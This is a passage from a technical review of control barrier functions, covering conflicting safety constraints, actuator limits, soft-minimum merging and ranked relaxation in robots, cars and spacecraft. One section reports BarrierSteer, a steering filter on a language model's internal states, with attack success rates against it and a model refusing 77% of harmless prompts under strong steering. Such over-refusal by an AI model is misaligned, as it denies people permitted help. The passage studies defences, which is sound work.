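The designer still has to make k large enough for the starting state. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, k must exceed the speed of approach to each edge divided by the distance to that edge, which here means k > 2. With k = 1 on both sides, ψ₂ would be −1, and the guarantee would not apply to this car. With a suitable k, the method covers every starting state strictly inside the corridor, but only because the command is unlimited. A car that starts close to an edge and moves towards it fast needs a very large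 acceleration.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated unicycle, a simple vehicle controlled through its forward acceleration and turning rate. It had to stay in a wavy corridor, |sin x + y| ≤ 1. The proposed command was to drive straight along the x-axis, a path that touches the edges but doesn't cross them. With both edges merged into one barrier, the filter's command grew without bound after about 2.22 seconds, near the middle of the corridor, where the merged barrier's gradient is zero. With two barriers, the filter worked throughout. The unicycle's normals can also vanish, but only when it is standing still and facing along the corridor. Neither barrier's value is then changing, so both conditions hold whatever the command.

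### When steering and brakes are limited

Even with equal gains, the barriers can require more sideways acceleration than a car can produce. With a common k, the barriers in the lane example also admit a car at the left edge moving right at 2k m/s. In that state ψ₂ is zero, and the right-edge barrier requires a leftward acceleration of 2k² m/s². For k = 2, the smallest value that admits the car in the example, this is 8 m/s². A smaller k reduces the required acceleration but also excludes states from which the car could easily have stopped.

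A barrier based on braking distance wastes less. For lane keeping, Ames and colleagues use

b = (distance to the edge that the car is approaching) − v²/(2a_max)

where a_max is the largest permitted sideways acceleration. If the car pushes back at a_max, the braking distance shrinks exactly as fast as the remaining distance, so b stays constant. A permitted command therefore always meets the condition. Only one edge counts at a time, and the barrier switches edges when the car's sideways velocity changes direction.

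In their simulation, a car 6 feet wide drove at 27.7 m/s on a curved road with 12-foot lanes. Its centre could move about 0.9 m either way, and its sideways acceleration could not exceed 0.3g, or 2.9 m/s². With these limits, the barrier allows a sideways speed of up to 2.3 m/s at the centre of the lane. The car stayed within both the position and acceleration limits.

In their cruise-control example, the required following distance conflicts with a limit on braking. The safety requirement is D ≥ 1.8v, where D is the distance to the car in front in metres and v is the car's own speed in m/s. This matches the driver's rule that the distance in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. With unlimited brakes, b = D − 1.8v is a good barrier, because braking hard enough always makes it rise. For comfort, though, the car may brake at no more than 0.25g. Braking at that limit contributes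 only 4.4 m/s to the rate of change of b, so if the car is at the minimum distance and closing at more than 4.4 m/s, it cannot keep to the rule.

For example, suppose a car at 22 m/s approaches one at 10 m/s. The rule requires a gap of 39.6 m. At that distance the car is closing at 12 m/s, and b falls at 7.6 m/s even under full permitted braking, so the car should have started braking much earlier.

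Ames and colleagues compute how much earlier by assuming that the lead car brakes as hard as it can and that the following car immediately does the same. For each later time t, they add the distance lost by then to 1.8 times the following car's speed at t. The largest sum is the distance the following car needs now. If both cars can brake at 0.25g, this formula gives about 82 m for the example. A simpler formula multiplies 1.8 by the following car's initial speed instead of its speed at t, and gives about 118 m. If the closing speed is below 4.4 m/s, the first formula still gives just 1.8v.

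In simulations that started 150 m behind a slower car, the original barrier kept the following distance but broke the limits on acceleration. Both new barriers kept the distance and stayed within the force limits. With them, the car braked earlier and took longer to reach its cruising speed, and it followed more closely with the first formula than with the simpler one. The calculation ignores air resistance, which only helps the car slow down. It also assumes no reaction delay and a known limit on the lead car's braking, and an error in either could be dangerous.

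These two designs make each requirement compatible with its own actuator, but they do not show that lane keeping and cruise control are compatible with each other. Ames and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

### Removing the states where barriers conflict

Breeden and Panagou address combinations of barriers directly. They seek a viability domain, a set of safe states in which the machine can remain forever using permitted commands. They first shrink each safe set by designing its barrier for a weaker machine, an approach that narrowly failed in the sharp corner of the previous section.

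Adding a third wall through the tip of the corner, at right angles to the robot's path, removes the conflict. This wall doesn't rule out any more positions, because the first two walls already keep the robot on the correct side of it, but its barrier limits the robot's speed. The barrier allows only speeds from which the robot can stop by braking at 0.83, so the robot never reaches the states where the first two barriers conflict.

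The general algorithm repeats this step:

1. Find the states where at least two barriers are exactly zero.
2. Among these, find the states where no permitted command stops all of those barriers from falling below zero.
3. Group the conflicting states into clusters and choose one.
4. Add a barrier whose safe set excludes the whole cluster, and start again.

The search can ignore states where fewer than two barriers are zero. When a barrier is above zero, it may fall, and its constraint only limits how fast. The filter used with this algorithm can loosen that limit by multiplying each α by a factor of at least 1, at a penalty. The factor has no effect when the barrier is zero, because α(0) = 0, so the loosening can't let the machine leave the safe set.

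If the algorithm finishes with some states left, the filter has a solution at all of them. The algorithm may instead remove every state, or add so many small barriers that the computation becomes impractical. The set of remaining states also tends to be smaller than the largest possible viability domain.

Breeden and Panagou applied the algorithm to a rotating body, a simplified version of a spacecraft that carries a sensitive instrument. The instrument must not point within given angles of two fixed directions, such as those of two bright objects. These exclusions form two cones, which overlapped in the simulation. The rotation rate and each of the three components of angular acceleration were limited. Breeden and Panagou first designed both cone barriers for an angular acceleration of at most 1/√3 of the component limit.

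This left two clusters of conflicting states, in the notches on either side of the overlap. An instrument turning into a notch has to avoid both cones at once, much like the robot in the corner. The algorithm added one cone for each notch, for a total of four, and chose them so that their normals did not oppose those of the existing barriers. The new cones also prevent the instrument from pointing in some directions that were safe. The paper notes that an engineer working by hand might cover both notches with one larger cone, which would be simpler.

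The computation took 1,052 seconds, but only 0.30 seconds when the sampling was ten times coarser. Coarse sampling is safe only if the barriers have enough margin to cover the states between the samples, so a faster check may require more cautious barriers.

### Certifying a whole region

The margin that Tan and Dimarogonas compute at a single state can also show that the conditions are compatible at nearby, unchecked states. Suppose the best command at some state meets every condition with a margin t, and the conditions for that command change by at most L per unit of distance between states. Then the same command still works at every state within a distance of t/L. Their algorithm covers the safe set with cubes and computes the margin at each centre. If a margin is negative, the algorithm has found a conflict and stops. Otherwise, if the margin is too small for the whole cube, it divides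 the remainder into smaller cubes.

One test used a two-dimensional system that had to stay in a ring between two ellipses. With each component of the command limited to 3, the algorithm certified the ring in 169 seconds. None of the 200 squares in the first round passed, but 3,204 of the 4,869 smaller squares in the second round did, and the third round certified the rest. With a limit of 2, the algorithm found a conflict within 23 seconds.

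The two barriers in this example add up to 1 everywhere, so they are parallel in Kim and colleagues' sense and would be compatible without the limit on the command, which is the only cause of the conflict. At the state the algorithm found, close to the outer ellipse, the system's own motion lowers the outer barrier by about 6.0 per second, and the strongest permitted command raises it by only 5.6. The barrier therefore falls by about 0.4 per second, but the condition allows a fall of only 0.03.

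The method needs few assumptions about the shape of the barriers, and any definite answer it returns is exact. It always finishes if the barriers are compatible with some margin and the commands are bounded. If the margin shrinks to zero somewhere, it may keep dividing cubes forever unless the designer sets a minimum cube size and accepts that the result may be "undecided". The main drawback is that the number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits only small systems.

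Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2025), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, check only the corners of a region and infer that the constraints are compatible everywhere between them. This inference can fail. In their counterexample, the state x lies between 0 and 3, the command is a single number between 0 and 10, and the constraints are

(x − 4)²u ≤ 10 − x

u ≥ x

The two constraints are compatible at the corners x = 0, where the command can be anything from 0 to 0.625, and x = 3, where it can be anything from 3 to 7. But they conflict between those corners at x = 1.5, where the first requires u ≤ 1.36 and the second requires u ≥ 1.5.

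The paper gives three conditions under which this can't happen. All three require c in the constraint A·u ≥ c to be a convex function of the state. They also restrict how A may curve, and sometimes the sign of the command.

- **Intervals.** If each component of the command affects all the constraints in the same direction at a given corner, the designer can find a suitable range for each component separately. This needs no optimisation once a working command is known for each corner.
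- **A common command.** If one command works at every corner, it works throughout the region. A single linear program, an optimisation with a linear cost and linear constraints, finds such a command or shows that none exists.
- **Blending.** If each corner has its own command, a weighted average of the corners can use the same weighted average of the commands. This requires a further check on every pair of corners, to ensure that the change in A between them does not spoil the average.

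The third condition is easy to meet when A is constant, as it is for a linear system with linear barriers, because the pairwise check then holds automatically. In the counterexample, A changes too much for any choice of corner commands to pass. All of this work takes place before the machine runs, and the blended commands can replace the online optimiser. However, a failed test does not show that the constraints conflict. The number of corners can also be large, since a box in ten dimensions has 1,024.

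*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether constraints are compatible in some linear systems. It groups constraints whose normals lie along the same line. Each constraint in a group sets a lower or an upper bound on the same number, so the group is feasible when its largest lower bound is no greater than its smallest upper bound. If the lines of different groups are linearly independent and the command is unlimited, checking each group separately is enough. The same check can include command limits if they restrict each group's number independently.

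The bounds are linear in the state, so a linear program can determine whether the constraints are compatible throughout the region the barriers allow. It can also find the final gains, which play the role of κ in the lane example. When the region is bounded and all constraints share one final gain, checking the region's corners is enough to find the smallest gain that works.

In the lane example with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 5, the admitted positions and velocities form a four-sided region with only one critical corner. At that corner, the car is at the left edge and moving right at 10 m/s, and the two edges are compatible only if κ ≥ 4. The value κ = 2, which resolved the conflict in the centre of the lane, is therefore too small here. With κ = 4, the edges are compatible at every admitted state if the command is unlimited.

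At that same corner, ψ₂ is zero, so the right edge requires u ≥ 50 whatever κ is. No real car can accelerate sideways at 50 m/s². The method also detects this kind of obstacle, where adjusting κ cannot help and the designer must change the barriers themselves, for instance by choosing a smaller k₂.

The paper's example is a point moving along a line, with five limits on its position and velocity and a maximum acceleration of 2. The first design allowed a state where one constraint required an acceleration of 2.6. Halving the first gain of both position limits removed such states, and the constraints were then compatible for any common final gain of at least 7/19 (about 0.37).

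The grouping also works when more quantities have limits than there are commands, which Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not allow. In an aircraft simulation, the ailerons and rudder had to keep the roll rate, sideslip angle and sideways load within limits. The normals for sideslip and load lie along the same line, so the six constraints form only two groups. A filter that enforced only the roll rate and sideslip limits let the load reach 0.00975g, above its limit of 0.008g. The filter for all three quantities kept the load to 0.00771g and the other two within their limits, using two clamping operations instead of an optimiser. The theory covers only the linear model used to design the filter, so the evidence for the nonlinear aircraft is limited to this one simulated manoeuvre.

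## Merging several barriers into one

The designs so far keep the barriers separate, so the safety filter has a condition to meet for each of them. Aggregation merges the barriers into one function, which leaves the filter with a single condition. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*, use it to steer a simulated wheeled robot among six obstacles inside a walled area. The control inputs are the robot's forward acceleration and turning rate. Seven barriers constrain its position, one for each obstacle and one for the wall, and two more keep its speed between −1 and 9.

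All nine requirements hold exactly when the lowest barrier is at least zero, so the natural merged barrier is the minimum. However, the command affects the first derivative of the speed barriers but only the second derivative of the position barriers. Rabiee and Hoagg therefore replace each position barrier b with a high-order version, ψ = ḃ + 7b, before merging. Below, b₁ to b_N are the functions to be merged, after any such replacement.

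### From the minimum to the soft minimum

The plain minimum has a kink wherever two barriers tie for lowest. The filter reacts only to the lower barrier, so it switches from one barrier to the other at the kink. In the earlier lane example, the left and right edges have normals −1 and 1, so crossing the kink replaces an upper limit on the command with a lower limit, and the command can jump. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the plain minimum anyway. At a kink, it replaces the missing gradient with a set containing every weighted average of the tied barriers' gradients.

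Rabiee and Hoagg smooth the kinks instead, with the soft minimum

h = −(1/ρ) ln(e^(−ρb₁) + … + e^(−ρb_N))

The positive constant ρ sets the sharpness. Many papers write κ for it, but κ is already the rate in α(b) = κb.

To see how close h is to the true minimum m, note that no term in the sum exceeds e^(−ρm) and at least one equals it. The sum therefore lies between e^(−ρm) and N e^(−ρm). Taking logarithms and dividing by −ρ gives

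m − (ln N)/ρ ≤ h ≤ m

So h is conservative. If h is at least zero, every barrier is too, and the added margin is at most (ln N)/ρ. For nine barriers and ρ = 10, the value in the robot simulation, the margin is at most 0.22. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the same argument for a soft maximum. A designer can also merge barriers one at a time, as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) does, because each new barrier adds another exponential to the sum.

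Differentiating h gives

∇h = Σ wᵢ∇bᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(−ρbᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−ρbⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the merged gradient is a weighted average of the individual gradients. The lowest barrier has the most weight. With ρ = 10, a barrier that is 0.5 higher than another has about 1/150 of its weight.

The constraint normals average in the same way. If every barrier uses the same rate κ, the merged condition ḣ ≥ −κh becomes

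(Σ wᵢAᵢ)·u ≥ Σ wᵢcᵢ + κE/ρ

where E = −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ lies between 0 and ln N. Apart from the last term, which vanishes as ρ grows, this is just the separate conditions added together with the weights wᵢ. The weighting test for joint feasibility adds them in the same way, but it has to consider every possible weighting. The merged barrier uses only one, which depends on how close each barrier is to zero.

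### When the normals cancel

If the weighted normals add up to zero, the command has no effect on h. Whether the condition holds then depends on the drift, which is the change in h under a zero command.

The lane state worked out earlier is such a case. The car is in the centre of the lane and moving right at 2 m/s, and the gains are k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 5. Both ψ₁ and ψ₂ are 3, so each has a weight of one half and the normals −1 and 1 cancel. Under a zero command, ψ₁ rises by 2 per second and ψ₂ falls by 10, so h falls by 4. Since h = 3 − (ln 2)/ρ, the merged condition is

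4 ≤ κ(3 − (ln 2)/ρ)

This fails for every ρ when κ = 1, but holds when κ = 2 if ρ is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. As ρ grows, the smallest κ that works approaches 4/3, the same value as for the separate constraints.

The two filters still behave differently. With κ = 2, the separate constraints require a leftward acceleration between 4 and 8 m/s², but the merged one allows any command at this instant. If the car applies no acceleration, ψ₂ falls by 10 per second, when its own condition would allow only 6. The right edge then gains weight in the merged constraint, which for large ρ soon approaches the separate constraint u ≥ 4.

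With κ = 1, the separate constraints conflict at this state and nearby ones. The merged constraint is infeasible only at the tie, but near the tie it can require absurdly large accelerations. For large ρ, if the right edge outweighs the left by a small δ, the car must accelerate left at 6 + 1/δ or more, which is 16 m/s² for δ = 0.1 and 106 m/s² for δ = 0.01. If the left edge outweighs the right by 0.01 instead, the car must accelerate right at 94 m/s² or more. A tiny change of state therefore reverses the direction of a huge required acceleration, even though neither edge is dangerous.

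Equal gains (k₁ = k₂) also fix the problem with the merged barrier. They make the drifts of ψ₁ and ψ₂ equal and opposite, so the drifts cancel at the same state as the normals.

The stage at which the designer merges the barriers also matters. Kim and colleagues examine the single barrier 1 − y² for a lane with |y| ≤ 1, which is the product of the distances to the two edges. At the centre of the lane, the high-order condition built from this barrier does not depend on the command and holds only if the sideways speed v is at most √(c₁c₂/2), where c₁ and c₂ are the gains. With both gains at 2, the limit is 1.4 m/s. If the designer instead takes the soft minimum of the two distances and then differentiates it, the second time derivative at the centre is −ρv². With the same gains and ρ = 10, this lowers the limit to 0.61 m/s, and a larger ρ, which makes the minimum sharper, lowers it further.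 Rabiee and Hoagg avoid this term by merging the ψ functions instead of the original barriers.

Two normals can cancel only if they are exactly opposite. In the closing wedge, the shortest average of the normals has length ξ = 0.45, so the command always affects h. Three or more normals can cancel without any two being exactly opposite. For example, the normals of the three walls 120 degrees apart cancel when all three walls are equally close.

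### One constraint and a formula

Rabiee and Hoagg (2024), in *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints*, show that cancellation away from the boundary of the merged safe set need not stop the filter. They add a variable μ to the condition:

ḣ + α(h) + μh ≥ 0

Raising μ lets h fall faster while h is positive, at a cost of ½γμ². Like the loosening factor in Breeden and Panagou's filter, μ has no effect when h is zero. In the lane state with κ = 1 and a large ρ, μ = 1/3 is enough, which amounts to raising κ to 4/3. With A and c now standing for the merged constraint, the best command is

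u = u₀ + [max(0, c − A·u₀) / (|A|² + h²/γ)] A

This is the single-barrier projection formula plus one term that keeps the denominator positive when A is zero inside the safe set. The filter needs no optimiser, however many requirements h combines. Merging also helps when the constraints come from a prediction. In *Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints* (2023), merging reduces N + 1 constraints in the quadratic program to one.

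In the 2024 paper, the ground robot drove towards 2,500 random goals, at first without actuator limits. The robot met every safety constraint in every run. It could not reach some of the goals, because the original controller had no information about the obstacles and the filter only corrects its commands.

A barrier is a function of the state, so to include actuator limits in the merged barrier, Rabiee and Hoagg treat the acceleration and turning rate that reach the robot as two more state variables. The filter then sets how fast these change. A limit such as "acceleration at most 4" becomes an ordinary barrier, 4 minus the current acceleration. Four such limits bring the robot's total to 13 barriers. In the 2023 simulations, the robot reached four different goals without violating any of the barriers.

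The guarantee depends, however, on the merged normal being nonzero. The 2023 paper requires this everywhere on the boundary of the merged safe set, and the 2024 paper requires it only at boundary states where the drift does not raise h. The 2024 paper also gives a simple check, that no weighted average of the normals equals zero. Any pair of upper and lower limits on one quantity fails this check, including the robot's speed limits. But the check is sufficient, not necessary, and the two speed limits are harmless because their barriers add up to 10 and are therefore never both near zero.

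An obstacle and a brake limit are a more serious pair. When the robot is close to an obstacle and already braking as hard as it can, the obstacle's barrier requires more braking and the limit's barrier requires less. Both barriers can be near zero, so their normals may cancel on the boundary itself. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on whether the robot always starts braking early enough, which a designer would have wanted the method to determine. The four successful runs are encouraging but don't show that it always does.

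Merging barriers cannot produce a command that satisfies incompatible constraints. When the robot is touching a fixed eastern wall and a western wall 1 m away advances on it at 2 m/s, the separate conditions conflict immediately. A sharp merged barrier depends only on the nearer wall, so it lets the robot stand still or move west. This allows the filter to find a command for a little longer, but the walls still meet after half a second.

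### Choosing the sharpness

A small ρ makes the merged safe set unnecessarily small. At the centre of a lane, where both barriers equal 1, the merged barrier h is 1 − (ln 2)/ρ. If ρ is below 0.69, h is negative even there, so the merged safe set is empty. The amount subtracted grows with the number of barriers, but only logarithmically.

A larger ρ makes the gradient of the soft minimum turn faster near the kinks of the plain minimum, so a large ρ nearly brings the kinks back. Rabiee and Hoagg describe the drawback as a large gradient at those places, but the gradient is a weighted average of the barriers' gradients and is never longer than the longest of them. In the lane state, if the car does nothing, the gap between ψ₁ and ψ₂ changes by 12 per second. With ρ = 10, the right edge's weight goes from 10% to 90% in about 0.04 seconds, less than two steps of a controller that runs at 40 Hz.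 With ρ = 100, the change fits well inside one step, so the controller may miss it.

The merged barrier also depends on the units of the original barriers, because the soft minimum compares their values directly, even though one can be in metres and another in metres per second. Multiplying one barrier by ten leaves its own safe set unchanged but alters its weight in the merger. A designer therefore has to scale the barriers sensibly before choosing ρ. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) merges time-varying barriers and has a second parameter for the level at which the merged value saturates.

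Merging discards information about the individual requirements, whatever the value of ρ. A low h shows that some requirement is at risk but not which one. The filter can compute the weights to find out, but they depend on how close each requirement is to its limit, not on how important it is. A speed preference that is about to fail therefore gets more weight than a pedestrian-safety requirement that is slightly further from its limit. If the merged condition has no solution, the filter has no separate constraint to relax, so a designer who wants to relax the speed preference first must keep it out of the merged barrier.

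### Combining safe sets and infinitely many constraints

Some requirements are alternatives, so a system needs to meet only one of them. For example, a designer may be able to prove that a spacecraft with weak thrusters is safe in several small regions, each with its own controller, and the spacecraft needs to be in only one of them. The combined safe set is then the union of the regions, and its barrier is the maximum of the individual barriers instead of the minimum. Molnar and Ames smooth the maximum with the same kind of exponential formula.

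Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) keep the barriers separate in *SafeSpace* because, they argue, smoothing makes the filter more conservative. They add a variable to each barrier's condition that can loosen the condition whenever that barrier is not the highest, so only the regions with the highest barrier value restrict the command. When several regions tie, the spacecraft still needs one command that works for all of them, a requirement the paper calls "conjunctive compatibility". In simulations of pointing a spacecraft and holding its position, the combined region was much larger than a single one.

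Other problems have infinitely many constraints. A robot that relies on an emergency manoeuvre, for example, must be safe at every moment of that manoeuvre. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases without merging the constraints, and gives conditions under which a finite number of them is enough. It assumes that at every state on the boundary, a single direction of motion raises all the barriers that are at zero. This assumption excludes the hardest conflicts, such as two barriers with exactly opposite gradients reaching zero together.

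### Merged barriers inside a language model

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the soft minimum to a language model. The state is a long list of numbers taken at one layer of the model, and it changes with each word or part of a word that the model writes. The proposed command is the latest change in this list. The barriers are small neural networks trained on examples of safe and unsafe responses. When any barrier is negative, the filter alters the change before the model continues.

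One experiment used a separately trained barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud and violence, and tested a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, on 1,120 new prompts. An automated classifier judged the responses.

| Method | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| No barriers | 22.77% |
| One barrier at a time (average) | 4.74% |
| The two most violated barriers | 10.60% |
| All barriers, kept separate | 1.82% |
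| All barriers, merged | 0.86% |

The merged filter was also faster than the quadratic program, taking 8.8 milliseconds per correction instead of 275 in a timing test with 60 barriers.

It is less clear that the merged barrier did better because it represents the 14 requirements well. Its sharpness was 0.01, so when all 14 barriers are equal, h is 264 below their shared value. Unless the learned barriers take values in the hundreds, h is negative almost everywhere, and the filter pushes hard in a direction close to the plain average of the gradients. Higher sharpness brings h closer to the true minimum, but it gave worse results, with 4.26% harmful responses at a sharpness of 1 and 7.59% at 50.

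Strong steering can also make a model less useful. This experiment used a steering strength of 1 but measured only harmful responses. In another experiment with the same model and strength but a sharpness of 100, the model refused 77% of harmless prompts, up from 28% without barriers. At a strength of 0.01, it refused 29%, and attacks from a standard set succeeded 0.66% of the time, down from 23.89%. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded 25% of the time, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell by about half.

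Tran and colleagues do not test opposing constraints or report the angles between the barriers' gradients. All 14 barriers steer away from harmful text, and a barrier trained on one kind of harm also reduced the others, which suggests that many of them push in similar directions. A barrier against needless refusals would be a natural opposing constraint, but they measure refusals without constraining them. Their theorem states that the filter's correction always meets the merged condition, but its assumptions allow the merged gradient to be zero. The method assumes the model's internal state has no drift, so if the gradients cancelled while h was negative, no correction could meet the condition.

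## A walking robot that ranks its hazards

A designer who wants to choose which requirement gives way has to keep the barriers separate and rank them. Lee, Kim and Ames (2023) gave an early treatment of this approach in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* and tested it on a four-legged robot called the A1. In their hardware trial, two overlapping regions lay between the robot and its goal, one marked by heavy boxes and the other covered with artificial turf. The robot could not avoid both, so they gave avoiding the boxes priority over avoiding the turf.

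### Slack, weights and ranks

Slack is a variable s ≥ 0 that sets how far a command may miss a constraint. The condition A·u ≥ c becomes A·u ≥ c − s, and the filter adds a penalty on s to the quantity it minimises. Any command meets the softened condition if s is large enough, so softened constraints can never leave the program without a solution.

The usual penalty is squared. Suppose the constraints u ≥ 1 and u ≤ 0 both have slack, with weights of 10 and 1. Leaving the proposed command aside, the filter minimises

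10(1 − u)² + u²

and the answer is u = 10/11. The heavier constraint is still missed by 1/11. With weights of W and 1, the miss is 1/(W + 1), which no finite W brings to zero. A squared penalty is nearly flat close to zero, so a small violation of the heavier constraint costs less than it saves on the lighter one.

Slack can also be positive when there is no conflict. If u ≥ 1 is the only constraint and the proposed command is 0, minimising u² + 10(1 − u)² gives u = 10/11 again. Positive slack therefore doesn't show that the original constraints were incompatible, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. The barrier's safety guarantee holds only while the slack is zero.

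A strict ranking handles the constraints in order, without weights. If u ≥ 1 ranks first, the controller finds the smallest possible violation of it, which is zero. Among the commands that keep that violation at zero, it then chooses u = 1, which violates the second constraint least. Reversing the ranks gives u = 0.

A penalty proportional to s, instead of s², comes closer to this. The filter then minimises 10(1 − u) + u, which is smallest at u = 1, so the heavier constraint holds exactly. Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026) built a fast solver around such penalties in *ElastiQP*. If the constraints are compatible, the solver returns the same command as a program without slack, provided each weight exceeds the rate at which the objective would fall if that constraint were loosened. In one test, they used control problems for a humanoid with 28 joints and tightened one constraint until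 it conflicted with the others. Their solver violated one constraint, while two solvers with squared penalties violated 28 and 29. The ElastiQP solver took 54 microseconds on average when it started from the previous solution.

Even so, proportional weights do not guarantee a ranking, because several lower-ranked constraints can together outweigh a higher one. If eleven constraints with a weight of 1 each require u ≤ 0, the filter minimises 10(1 − u) + 11u and sets u = 0, which violates the heavier constraint. As with the soft minimum, the effect of the weights also depends on the units of the constraints.

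### Two programs for two barriers

Let b₁ be the barrier for region 1, the more dangerous region, and b₂ the barrier for region 2. Lee and colleagues consider states where b₁ is positive and b₂ is already negative, so the robot is inside region 2 when the conflict arises. The condition ḃ₂ ≥ −α₂(b₂) then requires b₂ to rise. With α₂(b) = b, a robot 0.5 m inside region 2 must move outwards at 0.5 m/s or more, and region 1 may be in the way.

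Their first method, Relaxed-CBF-QP, gives slack to the lower-ranked barrier only:

minimise |u − u₀|² + ws²

subject to ḃ₁ ≥ −α₁(b₁), ḃ₂ ≥ −α₂(b₂) − s and s ≥ 0

The slack has the same effect as shrinking region 2. In the example, s = 0.5 lets the robot stay at its present depth, as if the region's radius were 0.5 m smaller, and a larger s lets it go deeper. If w is zero, slack carries no penalty and the second barrier has no effect.

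The second method, Hierarchical-CBF-QP, starts by running the filter with b₂ as the only barrier. This gives a command û₂ and a rate of change ḃ₂(û₂), which becomes a target:

minimise |u − u₀|² + ws²

subject to ḃ₁(u) ≥ −α₁(b₁) and ḃ₂(u) + s = ḃ₂(û₂)

Here s may be positive or negative. It measures how far b₂'s rate of change is from what it would be if the filter enforced b₂ alone.

The two programs give the same command for the same w if u₀ breaks the second condition and the two conditions conflict. When u₀ breaks the second condition, enforcing it alone moves the command exactly to that condition's boundary, so the target is −α₂(b₂) and the slack measures the same shortfall in both programs.

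They can differ when u₀ already meets the second condition. Take a robot that commands its velocity, with u₀ = (0, 0) and two constraints:

- The first hazard requires u₁ ≥ 1.
- The second has the normal (−0.6, 0.8) and the offset −1, so standing still meets it with room to spare.

Relaxed-CBF-QP gives (1, 0), which meets both conditions without slack. Hierarchical-CBF-QP with w = 1 gives (1, 0.29). Moving east lowers the second barrier's rate of change, and the added northward motion recovers part of the loss. The resulting command is more cautious about the lower-ranked hazard, but it is changed further, though neither condition requires this.

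### More than two ranks

With more barriers, the simplest extension is a single program with a separate slack and weight for each barrier below the top one. Lee and colleagues found the results too sensitive to the weights. A poor choice could improve a lower-ranked barrier at the expense of a higher one. They therefore propose a step-by-step version, Explicit-H-CBF-QP:

1. For each lower-ranked barrier, run the filter with that barrier alone and record the target rate.
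2. Solve the two-barrier program for b₁ and b₂, and record the slack s₂*.
3. Fix ḃ₂(u) + s₂* = ḃ₂(û₂) as a constraint, add b₃ with a new slack, and solve again.
4. Continue down the ranking. The last program gives the command.

A lower-ranked barrier can no longer change the rates already fixed above it, but this doesn't make the hierarchy strict, contrary to what Lee and colleagues state. In a strict hierarchy, no slack can be reduced without increasing a higher-ranked one. That condition doesn't hold while each step also penalises departures from u₀. Suppose u₀ = 0, the second barrier requires u ≥ 1, the top barrier allows anything up to 5, and w = 10. Step 2 gives u = 10/11 and a slack of 1/11, although u = 1 would need no slack. The later steps preserve this unnecessary slack.

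Fixing each rate exactly also leaves less freedom to choose a command. For a command with two components, fixing ḃ₂ and ḃ₃ determines it completely unless their normals are parallel. A fourth barrier then has no influence. A strict method would instead minimise only the violation at each rank, pass the result to later steps as a limit they may improve on, and consider u₀ last.

### The simulation and the hardware trial

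In the simulation, the filter modelled the robot as a point whose acceleration was the control input, with each component between −5 and 5. A separate controller turned the filtered command into leg movements. The robot had 20 seconds to get from (0, 0) to (−12, 10). The barrier for each region was the distance to its centre minus its radius, and two more barriers set straight boundaries for the course.

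The weight w depended on how deep the robot was in region 2:

- w = γ₀ outside the region
- w = γ₀(1 + Δγ|b|) inside it, where b is the region's barrier

Lee and colleagues drew γ₀ from a normal distribution with mean 3 and Δγ from one with mean 1.5, both with variance 1, and ran a simulation for each pair. They scored each run on its tracking error, final distance from the goal and total slack. The final distance counted 1,000 times as much as the tracking error at any one earlier moment.

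With Relaxed-CBF-QP, the robot stayed close to its planned path and went through the middle of region 2. With Hierarchical-CBF-QP, it made a wider detour and violated region 2's barrier by less, while staying out of region 1. Raising γ₀ reduced the violation further but increased the tracking error. If the weights were too large, the robot strayed so far that it had trouble getting back to its path.

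The published simulation settings cannot all be right. One boundary requires x ≥ −0.2, which rules out the goal. Region 1 has centre (−1, 5.5) and radius 4, so it contains the centre of region 2 at (−1, 4.5), and a path through the middle of region 2 would enter region 1. The barriers depend only on position, but the command is an acceleration. This requires a high-order version of the barriers, which the paper does not describe. A reader therefore cannot reproduce the simulation from the paper alone.

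The hardware trial's layout was about a third of the size and makes more sense. Region 1 was centred at (−1.7, 1.5) with a radius of 1.7 m, and region 2 at (−0.35, 1.8) with a radius of 1.34 m. The goal was at (−4, 3.34). If the trial kept the same boundaries and the faulty one should read x ≤ 0.2, the only way past region 1 was a gap 0.2 m wide that lay entirely inside region 2.

Lee and colleagues put a lightweight box at the centre of region 2. The robot reached its goal with both programs, but it hit the box with Relaxed-CBF-QP. With Hierarchical-CBF-QP, it avoided the box and did not go as deep into the region. The researchers note that a heavier box might have stopped the robot.

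This is weak evidence that the second program is better. The paper shows one run of each and does not give the weight used for Relaxed-CBF-QP. Its conclusion describes that program as taking only the top constraint into account, which would be true only if the penalty on slack were close to zero. The two programs give the same result in many conflicts when their weights are equal, so a low weight may explain the collision.

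The trial also may not have used the best weights for Hierarchical-CBF-QP. It used γ₀ = 5 and Δγ = 1.3, but Lee and colleagues examined no γ₀ above 5, so a larger value might have scored better.

### Where the ranking comes from and when it is enough

Someone has to rank the hazards. It is easy to put immovable boxes above turf, but a designer may have no good reason to rank every pair. Some methods therefore leave some pairs unranked, and others look for the constraint that causes the conflict before relaxing any constraint.

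The top-ranked constraint must also be feasible within the command limits, since neither program gives it any slack. If the barrier for region 1 does not allow for the braking distance, the robot can reach a state where neither program has a solution. Hierarchical-CBF-QP also requires each lower-ranked barrier to be feasible on its own, because otherwise û₂ does not exist. This requirement could fail when the robot is deep inside region 2 and α₂ requires it to leave quickly.

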